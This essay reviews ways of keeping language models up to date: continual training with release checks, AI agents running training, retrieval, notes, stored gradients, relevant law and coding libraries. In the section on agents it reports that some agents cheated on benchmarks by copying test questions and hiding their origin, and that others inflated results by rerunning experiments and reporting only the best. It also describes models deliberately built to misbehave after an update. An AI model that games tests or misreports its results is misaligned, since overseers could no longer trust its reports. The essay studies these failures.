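This is a strong argument against letting a model change while people are using it, but a weaker one against a loop that trains a copy on new web pages, freezes it, tests it and then releases it. The Initiative accepts that evaluation works for separate versions like these, as long as evaluators test each one.

A thorough test is hard to fit between two releases. Software can run thousands of prompts in a few hours. But if experts needed two weeks to find out whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, they could examine at most 26 versions a year. That would be enough for monthly releases, but not for weekly ones or for Composer, the coding model that Cursor can update every five hours.

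One compromise is to run automated tests on every version and call in experts when the results have moved too far. The Initiative proposes limits of this kind, which it calls drift bounds. The operator should measure drift from the last version that experts examined. Otherwise, if each monthly version may score up to one point below the previous one, a year of updates can lower the score by twelve points without any version failing.

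The limits should cover behaviour as well as how far the weights have moved. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's answers can guarantee how it will behave after an update, because two models can give identical answers to every question and still respond differently to the same training.

Two models that give the same output can change by different amounts after the same training step. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights gives the same output with weights of 1 and 1 as with weights of 10 and 0.1. But the effect of a small training step on the output is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 in the first case and about 100 in the second, so the same step changes the second model's output about fifty times as much. Bakman and colleagues built language models that passed standard safety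 tests and then misbehaved after a single training step on harmless data. They made these models fragile on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary models are this fragile, but it is still a good reason to repeat the safety tests after every update, however small.

Repeated testing makes it more likely that a bad version will pass by luck. Suppose a loop retrains and retests the model after each failure, and a bad version has a 5% chance of passing. After twelve bad versions, the chance that at least one has passed is 46%. Test questions can also leak onto the web and into the next crawl. Developers can reduce both problems by limiting the number of attempts and keeping a second set of questions private for a final test.

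If a bad version gets through, an operator that has kept the old weights can return to an earlier one. This works well for faults that appear quickly, such as the flattery in a GPT-4o update that OpenAI began to withdraw within days. When a fault appears slowly, going back discards more learning. If it entered in March and comes to light in December, returning to February's version loses ten months of learning. If every later version shares the fault, the operator can find the faulty update fairly easily by testing the middle version and halving the range each time, which takes at most four tests for twelve versions. Retraining from that point takes longer, and none of this helps people who have already acted on bad advice.

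Frequent testing and rollback therefore answer much of the Initiative's argument when updates arrive as separate versions. They don't help with faults that tests miss and users don't report.

### AI agents as trainers

Much of the remaining human work is research: choosing a training method, preparing the data, running the experiments and interpreting the results. AI agents can already do a good deal of it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving each agent a small pretrained model, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agents received no training data or starter code. The benchmark used four models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct instructions for other software), creative writing and health advice.

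In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a small Google model that solved none of the programming problems it tried. Claude found a public dataset, removed examples that overlapped with the test, and started training the model on 203,178 examples. Training was too slow and timed out, so Claude cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file and trained again. After nine hours and twenty minutes, the model solved 37% of the problems. Claude's work cost $4.62, excluding the cost of the chip.

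The next table combines these results with newer ones from *TrainExplorer* (2026). The scores are weighted averages over all the tests and models.

| Who trained the models for the tests | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5% |
| Nobody, but the prompt included worked examples | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer, a team of agents running on GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
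| The models' own developers | 51.1% |

The best score rose from 23% to 39% between the March and November papers. Some of the improvement is easy, because untrained models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% mainly by fixing the format, and the newest agents have passed that. On function calling, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%, compared with 85% for the official versions. But the developers of the official versions were training general assistants, while each agent had to train for only one test.

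Agents working alone also tend to stay with the first method they try. In the TrainExplorer experiments, Claude Code changed its training strategy in only 9.5% of cases. TrainExplorer did so in 37.5%, helped by a library of over 300 research papers and a rule that each experiment changes one thing at a time. With the same language model, TrainExplorer scored 39.0% and Claude Code scored 31.7%. People designed TrainExplorer's procedure and set the standards for including papers in its library.

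Some agents in the March study cheated, though Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most violations, 12 in 84 runs. It copied test questions into its training data and in one case renamed the functions in them, apparently to hide their origin. Kimi K2.5 failed to train its model and submitted the developer's finished version instead. An agent that runs an update loop must therefore not have access to the questions in the release check. This is harder to arrange for new facts than for old ones, because an agent that searches the web can find the pages the questions come from.

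Agents can also repair some faults in behaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten faults, including deception and flattery. The agents proposed training methods and tested them in runs of about 30 minutes. Their best methods reduced the faults while largely preserving general ability, and did better than methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not improve the results.

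All of these tasks came with a score that the agents could try to raise. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents do best where success is easy to verify. An update loop can supply such scores for general ability and known faults in behaviour, but it has no equally good score for whether last week's news is true.

### Inventing methods and reporting results

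Agents have done much worse at inventing new training methods. Owen and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a method that improved on a strong existing one. The test compared their results with a method that people had recently invented and neither agent had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

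GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's score accounts for a considerable slowdown in training, and a more generous assessment puts it at 35%. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human paper in their training data. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up. Neither fully solved the task, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

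Both original agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best scores, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the purpose as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If ten runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a useless method can appear to work. Sol's report didn't mention the repeated runs and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing, so the researchers had to check everything themselves.

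These results come from one task. For an update loop, the low scores matter less than the inflated results, because a loop can run for years on methods that people have already invented. PostTrainBench comes closer to measuring how well agents choose among those methods. A self-directed system would have to judge its own updates, and these agents presented chance variation as progress when they had nothing better to report. Scheduled automatic updating avoids part of this problem because a fixed program can compute the score and count the attempts.

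Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on real tasks from its work. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, also from November, agents at AI companies write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

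### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems that keep learning after release. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. The Act calls this a feedback loop. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, and the category includes software that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. For example, a recruitment tool that favours men might lead an employer to hire more of them, and then train on the hiring records. A model that learns from the web could create a similar loop if people published its mistakes and the next crawl collected them.

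The rule doesn't apply yet because a 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it keeps learning.

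The Act also lets a developer describe future changes when a high-risk system first goes through its conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements. Changes that follow the description do not require a new assessment.

American law has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since the end of 2022, the Food and Drug Administration has been able to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer of software that reads X-rays, for instance, can set out which changes it intends to make, how it will collect data and retrain the model, and how well each new version must perform. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release versions that follow it without applying again. Any other change that would normally need approval still needs it.

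This is close to a legal form of scheduled automatic updating, because the regulator approves the update procedure and the tests instead of every version. It suits a device with a narrow task and a measurable error rate. A general model that learns from the web would be much harder to cover, because nobody can describe in advance the news it will learn from.

If an update causes harm, people also have to determine who is legally responsible. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025), a law professor at Georgetown University, describes a case where this is difficult. A developer builds a model that doesn't discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but had little ability to notice or prevent it. Responsibility is easier to assign when one company collects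 the pages, trains the model and releases the same version to everyone, because that company controls every step and can keep records.

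## Looking things up instead of changing the weights

Retrieval avoids most of this checking because there are no new weights to test or withdraw. A model with web search can also use a page that appeared an hour ago. But it still has its old weights, which affect whether it searches, what it searches for and which version of a fact it gives.

### Knowing when to search

Models usually search when a question obviously needs recent information. *Look It Up* (2025) reports that the models it tested did so for 87.5–93.9% of such questions. Models can also detect, to some extent, when a question falls outside their knowledge. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), five commercial models without search declined to answer 43–77% of questions about news from after their training, but at most 0.5% of questions within their knowledge.

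Many requests give no hint that anything has changed. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) uses two kinds of request about people who died or left office between February and June 2026. A direct request asks whether Tony Hoare, a British computer scientist who died in March, is alive. An indirect request asks for veteran British computer scientists who could write the foreword to a new book. The researchers kept an indirect request only if the model, with search turned off, suggested the dead person in all three attempts. If the same model left that person out when it could search, it had probably learned of the death.

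The table shows how often three models got the deaths right when using their developers' own search tools. Effort is how much the model reasons before answering.

| Model | Direct question, high effort | Indirect request, low effort | Indirect request, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 58.5% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 57.5% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 54.0% | 87.5% |

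When the researchers gave all the models the same search tool and recorded its use, most failures on requests about people who had died happened because the model never searched for news of the person. Poor search results were rarely the cause. Even at high effort, Claude Opus 4.7 made no search for 23% of these requests. Models did better with people who had left office, perhaps because office-holders change routinely. Extra reasoning helped almost entirely because it led models to check more often, so newer models may have narrowed the gap.

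Telling a model to check everything would mean a lot of searching. To list five speakers, for example, it would have to check that all five are alive, then check a replacement for anyone who has died. More searching can also do harm. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search made models worse at recognising questions that have no answer.

### Old terms and old pages

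A model that decides to search may write its query in outdated terms. An old model asked to repair a script for tabkit, our imaginary library, might search for "tabkit load error" and find mostly tutorials for version 2. *HistoRAG* (2026) measured a similar effect in a collection of documents from 1950 to 1979. When queries used 1960s German computing terms, such as *Lochkarte* (punched card), 48% of the top results came from the 1960s, compared with 38% for a broader query.

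Adding a date to the query can help. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) found that legal research agents were biased towards the period of their training cutoff. One agent trained with reinforcement learning on dated legal questions included a date or period in 502 of its queries, compared with 97 to 227 for other agents built on the same language model. Its answers also matched the relevant date more often.

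The ranking software can also be out of date. Many search tools use a language model to turn the query and every passage into lists of numbers, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) shows that this model may associate a question with a particular answer and favour passages that contain it. If it learned about tabkit from version 2, a question about opening a table could rank pages containing `load` first. Updating the main model would not fix this, because the bias is in the weights of the search tool's model.

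### Two versions of the same fact

Even when the right page is among the search results, the other pages can mislead the model. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran models on questions they had answered wrongly, giving them only the pages they needed. If a model now answered correctly, the researchers put the other pages back. If it then failed again, those pages had misled it. This was the main source of error in the two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Search still raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on these difficult questions from 48.6% to 70.1%.

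A model that always relies on the newest page can still give a wrong answer. A page from 2026 may name Taylor Swift as the artist with the most Album of the Year awards, but that answer is wrong if the question covers everyone who has won, including sound engineers. Irrelevant pages can also make answers worse, as they probably did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Daily Oracle tests, and coding models sometimes don't use the documentation they are given.

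A model that searches the web often answers without opening any of the pages it finds. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked models about 225 facts that had changed after the models were trained. GPT-5.6 Luna, using its own search tool, relied only on the short extracts in the search results in 53.6% of cases. In one case it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. Across seven model set-ups with identical search results, answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model read only extracts, and 1.3% of the time when it opened a page and cited it.

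Those figures alone don't prove that reading the page helps, since models may skip pages on harder questions. In a more convincing test, Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page, and none when the researchers put the page in its input.

Walters and colleagues also looked inside three models as they chose between a footballer's old and new clubs. Two of the models, when they failed, favored the new club partway through the network but switched to the old one in the final layers. The prompt in this test also stated the old club as a fact, so the page was competing with that statement as well as with old knowledge in the weights.

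A model trained on a new fact may still give the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes models that have both versions in their weights and default to the older one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt produced the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases.

### Retrieval and training on the same real events

In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) compared retrieval (usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) with changing the weights, using events from January 2024 to October 2025. They used language models to extract 513 dated facts from Wikipedia in ten fields, including company leadership, sport and natural disasters. A typical fact is that Larry Ellison became the world's richest person on 10 September 2025.

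The questions about this period were of three types. The first needed a single fact, such as who was the richest person on 20 August 2025. The second needed facts from several dates, such as everyone who held the title during 2024. The third and hardest combined subjects, such as which company's rising share price made Elon Musk lose the title on 10 September 2025. The researchers also included questions about events before 2024 and a standard set of general questions whose answers don't change.

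The table shows the share of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B. ROME, MEMIT and WISE are knowledge-editing methods, which try to change individual facts in a model through small, targeted edits to its weights.

| Method | Before 2024 | One fact | Several dates | Several subjects | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 1% | 2% | 46% |
| ROME | 11% | 3% | 1% | 0% | 45% |
| MEMIT | 25% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 43% |
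| WISE | 47% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 47% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35% | 71% | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| One search | 11% | 80% | 40% | 17% | 45% |
| Repeated searches | 6% | 65% | 47% | 32% | 48% |
| Chronos | 50% | 92% | 64% | 61% | 51% |

Editing failed almost completely. After WISE had processed the changes in who was the richest person, the model answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates in the example, including three when someone else held the title. Later edits had overwritten earlier ones. The fine-tuned model learned many single facts but could hardly combine them, and it lost some older knowledge.

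The comparison's setup favours retrieval in some ways. Retrieval searched short, dated facts instead of web pages that contradict each other. The fine-tuning used a small LoRA adapter, and the paper mentions neither replay nor the rewording that made training more effective in other studies.

In other ways the test is unfair to retrieval. The model scored low on events before 2024 largely because it was told to answer only from the retrieved facts, which began in 2024. Each search also returned only four facts, fewer than the seven entries in the history of the richest person.

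#### How Chronos orders the evidence

Chronos is the researchers' own retrieval method. It first works out which people, things and dates a question is about. It then scores each stored fact by

0.75 × similarity + 0.25 × e^(−Δ/180)

where similarity measures how closely the fact matches the search term, and Δ is the number of days between the fact and the period in the question. A fact from within the period has a Δ of 0. With a similarity of 0.6, it scores 0.70, slightly more than a fact that matches better (0.9) but is two years off, which scores 0.68.

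Chronos arranges the chosen facts by date and prompts the model to add relevant earlier events from memory. The model then looks for gaps and either fills them itself or searches again. Finally, Chronos links the facts about each person or thing into a separate history and adds the result, called an Event Evolution Graph, to the model's input as text.

In the example about Musk, the stored facts included that Ellison became the richest person on the day Oracle's shares surged, but not how the two events were connected. The model's own weights supplied the missing fact that Ellison had co-founded Oracle. Retrieval therefore works better with a model that has already learned a lot, even if some of its knowledge is old.

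Each part of the method helped on some questions. With GPT-4o, leaving out the separate histories cut accuracy on questions about several dates from 67% to 50%. Leaving out the model's own memories cut the score on events before 2024 from 64% to 6%, which confirms that ordinary retrieval did badly there because it couldn't use those memories. The results for questions about several subjects are less precise because there were only 59 such questions.

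Grouping facts by event doesn't always help a model tell which one is current. When Lee and colleagues tested models on mixed news streams, providing key facts grouped this way raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 89.7% to 95.3%, while selecting relevant articles raised it only to 90.2%. The grouping helped models count events and put them in order. But it lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on questions about the most recent update, perhaps because it gave the models more candidates to choose from.

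### Facts that change again and again

*Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models follow a fact through several changes. In its benchmark, OAKS, models read a long text in pieces of about 2,000 tokens and answer the same questions after every piece. One part has about 1,200 questions on synthetic facts scattered through long texts, and the other has 870 multiple-choice questions on 39 novels. The correct answer to each question changes 4.7 times on average.

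The 14 models averaged 39.4% accuracy on the synthetic facts and 57.5% on the novels. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on the synthetic facts, at 66.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the novels, at 76.7%. Frequent changes made the task harder. On the synthetic facts, average accuracy fell from 42.2% for answers that changed least often to 33.3% for those that changed most often.

When the correct answer changed, the models that Kim and colleagues analysed in detail switched to the new answer only 38% of the time. In 21% of cases, they kept an answer that was now wrong. When nothing had changed, they still switched to a wrong answer 32% of the time.

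Reasoning before answering raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 43% to 56%, mainly because the model completely missed fewer changes. It also became slightly more likely to lose a correct answer it had already found.

Retrieving the 30 most relevant pieces instead of supplying the whole text made little difference on average, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's score on the synthetic facts from 66.3% to 51.3%. The researchers also tried memory systems, which store and update information as the text arrives. With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, plain retrieval scored 32.4% and the best memory system, MemAgent, scored 31.3%. On the answers that changed most often, MemAgent scored slightly higher, at 29.1% against 27.5%.

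These results show that long inputs and stored notes don't automatically keep a model up to date. They are weaker evidence about how well good notes could work, because a small 2024 model was managing the notes. Web pages also often have dates, which make it easier to tell which of two conflicting statements is newer.

### Notes as a substitute for training

The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that written notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model writes short notes that every later copy will see, such as "This company prefers me to communicate in German". It also writes longer documentation, which later copies can open when they need it.

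The essay estimates how long this could last. Suppose a model can take in a million tokens and needs half of them for the task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes about each, the notes fill the other half after 50 days. By then, the developer may have released a better model that can compress the notes. Developers could also train models to write useful notes by rewarding a model when a new copy using its notes does well on later tasks, with a penalty for longer notes. The author has not tested this training method.

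The argument for looking up facts is strong. One line stating that tabkit 3 uses `open_table` instead of `load` gives the model the information it needs. Lookup also lets a company keep its private information out of shared weights and move to a new model without repeating any training.

Some of the essay's readers replied that notes cannot carry every kind of knowledge. A language model can read the rules of chess and play a game, but reading has not made one play as well as the best humans. Reading may also not be enough to make a model fluent in a new scientific theory or give it the habits of an experienced editor. Another essay, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, suggests this is because learning from the input probably recombines concepts the model already has, whereas changing the weights could create new ones.

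Most of this is argument, but the second essay describes one relevant experiment. Researchers had a model learn Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with little written material, from text in its input. An ordinary model lost much of its ability in Manchu after it moved on to Kalamang. When the researchers added components whose weights kept changing as the model read, it kept nearly all of that ability. This suggests that updating weights can preserve a skill that a model would lose if it relied only on a long input. However, a fairer test of notes would let the ordinary model reread the Manchu material when needed.

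Phukan and colleagues give a different reason to update the weights. Suppose a drought has driven the animals away from a famous wildlife reserve. A model planning a safari might check that the reserve is open and recommend it, because nothing in the request suggests looking for a drought. A model trained on recent news might remember enough to check, even if it had forgotten the details. Phukan and colleagues did not test whether such training has this effect, but if it does, it would address the failure that search handles worst, which is when the model doesn't know there is something to look up.

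They expect developers to combine the two methods, training the model regularly to shorten the period it knows nothing about and using search to cover the rest.

### Storing weight changes and applying them when needed

*Retrievable Gradients* (Su, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, ReGrad, that combines training and retrieval more closely. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error on a text. Training normally uses each gradient once and discards it. ReGrad stores one for every passage and applies it only when that passage is relevant to a question.

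1. The researchers first train a small LoRA addition, with weights θ, on questions and answers. They adjust it until one training step on a passage helps the model answer questions about that passage without seeing it.
2. The system computes a gradient *g* for every passage in the collection and stores it.
3. When a question arrives, a keyword search picks three passages. The system temporarily changes the weights to θ − α(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃), where α sets the size of the step, and restores θ after the answer.

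Without the preparation in step 1, the stored gradients made the model's answers worse than they were with no update, because they trained the model to repeat the passage rather than use it.

The next table gives average scores for Llama 3.1 8B on nine tests of general knowledge, law and medicine.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No documents | 50.3 |
| Continued training on the documents | 48.2 |
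| Passages in the input | 51.3 |
| No documents, after practice on similar questions | 58.8 |
| Passages in the input, after practice | 61.3 |
| Stored gradients | 64.4 |
| Stored gradients and passages in the input | 67.3 |

ReGrad was also trained on similar questions, so it is fair to compare it only with methods that were too. It scored about three points higher than putting passages in the input, and combining the two added another three.

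Su and colleagues did not test the method on facts that change, where it could have a particular weakness. If the search returned both an old and a new tabkit page, the system would add their gradients together. The model could not use the pages' dates to choose between them unless the pages were also in its input.

Storage is another problem. For a model with 1 billion weights, the gradient for a passage of up to 200 tokens takes up a few hundred kilobytes. At 300 kilobytes per passage, the gradients for the 2.9 billion tokens in one of TiC-LM's monthly updates would take up more than four terabytes. A new base model would also need a new set of gradients.

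### Speed, cost, citations and corrections

The approaches differ most in when the work happens and in what an operator can inspect or remove afterwards.

| | Retrieval | Notes | Training the weights | ReGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a new fact is available | Once the search tool finds the page | Once the note exists | After the next update passes its release check | After computing one gradient, in under 0.1 seconds |
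| Extra work per question | Searching and reading | Reading the notes | None | Searching and a small change to the weights |
| Source to cite | The page | Only if the note names one | None | The passage behind the gradient |
| Correcting an error | Remove or replace the page | Edit the note | Restore earlier weights or retrain | Delete the gradient |

Su and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B took 28 milliseconds to answer without documents, 31 with stored gradients and 35 with passages in the input. The differences were small because the passages were short and came from a local collection. A search agent on the open web does much more work. In Phukan and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 at high effort typically made 16 searches for a single request about people who might have died.

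Retrieval requires the model to read passages again for every question, while training and stored gradients do most of the computation in advance. Su and colleagues estimate that calculating a passage's gradient takes about as much computation as reading the passage three times. If ordinary retrieval reads three passages per question, stored gradients use less computation overall once users have asked more questions than there are passages in the collection. A busy chatbot could reach that point quickly, but a specialised archive with few users might never reach it.

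Citations make errors easier to find, even when the model has misread its source. In one of Walters and colleagues' tests, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to pages that contradicted those answers, so a reader who followed the link would have seen the mistake.

Corrections are also simplest with retrieval. When the paper on bixonimania, the invented eye disease, was retracted, an operator could have removed the paper from the search index the same day. If the model kept notes, the operator would also have to find every note that repeated the claim, which is difficult if the model didn't record its sources.

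## Programming as a test case

Software libraries are a good subject for comparing retrieval with training. They change on known dates, their developers publish the changes, and a computer can test the code a model writes by running it. Models also go out of date quickly in this field, as the TiC-LM results for PyTorch showed.

### How a library changes

A program uses a library through the library's application programming interface (API), the set of functions it offers, with their names, inputs and results. The library's developers add functions, change them and eventually remove some. Before removing a function, they usually deprecate it, which means it still works but they advise programmers in the documentation to stop using it.

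Many programmers keep using functions that have been deprecated. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated calls. Public code therefore still contains many old functions, and models learn from it.

SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, once let programmers call `scipy.histogram` to count how many values fall into each of several ranges. Its developers deprecated and then removed the function, so programmers now have to call `numpy.histogram` instead. A model trained mostly on older scripts may still write `scipy.histogram`, which will crash the program on a recent version of SciPy.

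Altered functions are easier to miss because their names stay the same. The `violinplot` function in Seaborn, a library for drawing charts, draws smoothed distributions. Programmers used to control the smoothing with the `bw` input, but version 0.13.0 deprecated it in favour of two new inputs, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o mini for a plot in version 0.13.0 with the smoothing set to 1.5. The model wrote `bw=1.5`, as years of tutorials do, and failed the test.

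### Documentation against memory

One remedy is to show the model the new documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works when the documentation contradicts what a model learned in training. The researchers collected 270 changes to popular Python libraries from versions released after December 2023, comprising 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 altered ones and 97 new ones. GPT-5 mini extracted the changes from release notes, and two of the researchers checked them. Eleven models with earlier cutoffs then had to write a short program demonstrating each change.

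The models first attempted the test with only a brief description of the change, then with the official documentation as well. In the last version, they also had to reason before writing code and review it afterwards without running it.

| What the model had | Programs that used the change | Share of those that ran | Share of all programs that used the change and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 74.6% | 42.6% | 34% |
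| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% | 58% |
| The same, with reasoning and self-review | 95.1% | 73.9% | 67% |

The first two columns of results are averages across models and kinds of change, and the last counts all 2,970 programs together. Reasoning and self-review raised the share of programs that ran by 7.5 percentage points, a relative gain of 11% that came mostly from the self-review.

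Altered functions were the hardest. With documentation, 58% of the programs that used an altered function ran, compared with 64% for new functions and 77% for replacements of deprecated functions. Adding documentation did not always help. GPT-4o mini produced 94 working programs for the 128 altered functions from the descriptions alone, but only 87 when it also had the documentation.

Ashik and colleagues' own analysis suggests that memory explains only some of these failures, although they present them as a conflict between documentation and memory. In the last version of the test, the models did not use the change in 195 programs, and only 16.4% of those used the old function, about 1% of all programs. In another 781 cases, the model used the change but the program crashed, often because the model gave the function the wrong inputs or relied on behavior the function doesn't have. Some of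 the wrong inputs may have come from memories of an older version, but many of these errors look like the mistakes anyone makes with an unfamiliar function.

The models were also old or small. They included CodeLlama, from 2023, and none of the open models had more than 34 billion weights. The strongest model tested, GPT-4o mini, produced working programs for 57% of the changes with descriptions, 72% with documentation and 80% with self-review. These figures don't describe what the best models of late 2026 can do.

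### Keeping versions apart

A model also has to write correct code for projects that stay on an old version of a library. Misra and colleagues tested this with 328 problems from 26 Python libraries, using versions released between 2014 and 2023. Each prompt names a version, and hidden tests check the model's code with that version installed. Most of the models had probably seen the relevant versions in training, so the difficulty was in telling one version from another.

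The best models of early 2025 solved about half of the problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8%. Asking models to reason step by step gave mixed results and lowered o1's score to 41.2%.

Running the code helped much more. When a model failed, the researchers showed it the error from one visible test and let it try again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on the hidden tests rose to 65.9%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 44.2% to 70.4%. After these repairs, Claude passed the visible test on 75.9% of the problems, ten points more than it scored on the hidden tests, so some repairs passed the visible test without fully solving the problem.

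Newer models are much better at programming in general, and they have probably improved at this too. It is hard to infer by how much, because general programming skill only moderately predicted scores on this benchmark. Across models, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with scores on SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, and 0.21 with scores on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems.

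The benchmark took people more than 350 hours to build. An update loop that needed a new test like it every month would still depend on a lot of human work.

### Letting the compiler find the mistakes

*Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, which needed less of that work and used stronger models. The test used the programming language Rust, whose compiler checks that every function exists and receives the right kinds of input before a program can run.

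The researchers took the 100 most downloaded Rust packages that had released a significant new version in the previous six months. GPT-5.3 Codex picked out those whose public functions had changed and wrote small programs that needed the changed functions. The researchers checked the 30 programs by hand, removed the code that used those functions, and asked seven models to write the missing code. Each model attempted each task twice without help and twice with the compiler's error messages and up to 15 rounds of correction.

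They also tried giving the messages while the model was still writing. A compiler normally rejects an unfinished program, so their software fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type of data. Any remaining error is likely to be the model's own. This method typically reported an error three lines after it occurred, compared with 89 lines when they waited for the finished file. During the longer delay, the model could build more code on the mistake.

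| Model | No feedback | Feedback after writing | Feedback while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.3% | 85.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 35.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 26.7% | 78.3% | 80.0% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 36.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.0% | 53.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 26.7% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 10.0% | 48.3% | 41.7% |

Scores are the share of attempts that passed the task's tests. Ordinary compiler feedback roughly doubled Opus 4.8's score, with no web search and no change to its weights. Earlier feedback helped GLM 5.2 considerably but made little further difference for the strongest model, whose scores of 85.0% and 86.7% differ by one attempt out of 60.

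Some of the initial failures were not due to old knowledge, because Rust is a strict language and models make mistakes in it even with functions they know well. The experiment did not compare results with older versions of the same packages, which would have separated the two causes.

A compiler also misses some errors. When Opus 4.8 got feedback while writing, all of its programs compiled, but 13% still failed their tests. A compiler can detect that a function now needs three inputs instead of two. But if a new version of the function takes the same inputs and returns its results in a different order, the old code still compiles and gives wrong answers.

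Python has no equivalent check before a program runs, so a missing function causes an error only when the program reaches that line. If an agent writes `load` for version 3 of tabkit, our imaginary library, and runs the code, Python raises an error because that function doesn't exist. The agent can then list the functions in the installed copy and find `open_table`. This is often better than a web search, because the installed copy is the version the project uses.

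Agents are less reliable when an error doesn't crash the program. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents extend their own programs in two to ten stages, with no outside test results. In the stages after a failure, the agents failed to notice the earlier error about 95% of the time, and the tests they wrote for themselves rarely covered earlier stages. The tasks involved new features rather than library changes, but an agent moving a project to a new library could easily make the same kind of mistake, such as replacing every call to `load` without checking that the monthly sales report is still correct.

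Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that an agent has learned the right lesson. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can make a correct repair but store a memory that is too general and harms later tasks. After fixing the tabkit script, an agent might note that it should always use `open_table`, and then break its next project, which still uses version 2.

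### What models choose when nobody asks

Errors help an agent finish a task despite outdated knowledge, but they don't lead it to choose current tools, because an old library that still works produces no error. A separate group of studies measures tool choice.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and told them to write a version number beside every library they used. Each model's typical choice was a version between 9 and 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff. For the models at both extremes, the researchers got the cutoff by asking the model, a method that Pęzik and colleagues found unreliable. GPT-5.4, which has a stated cutoff of August 2025, typically chose a version about 16 months older than that.

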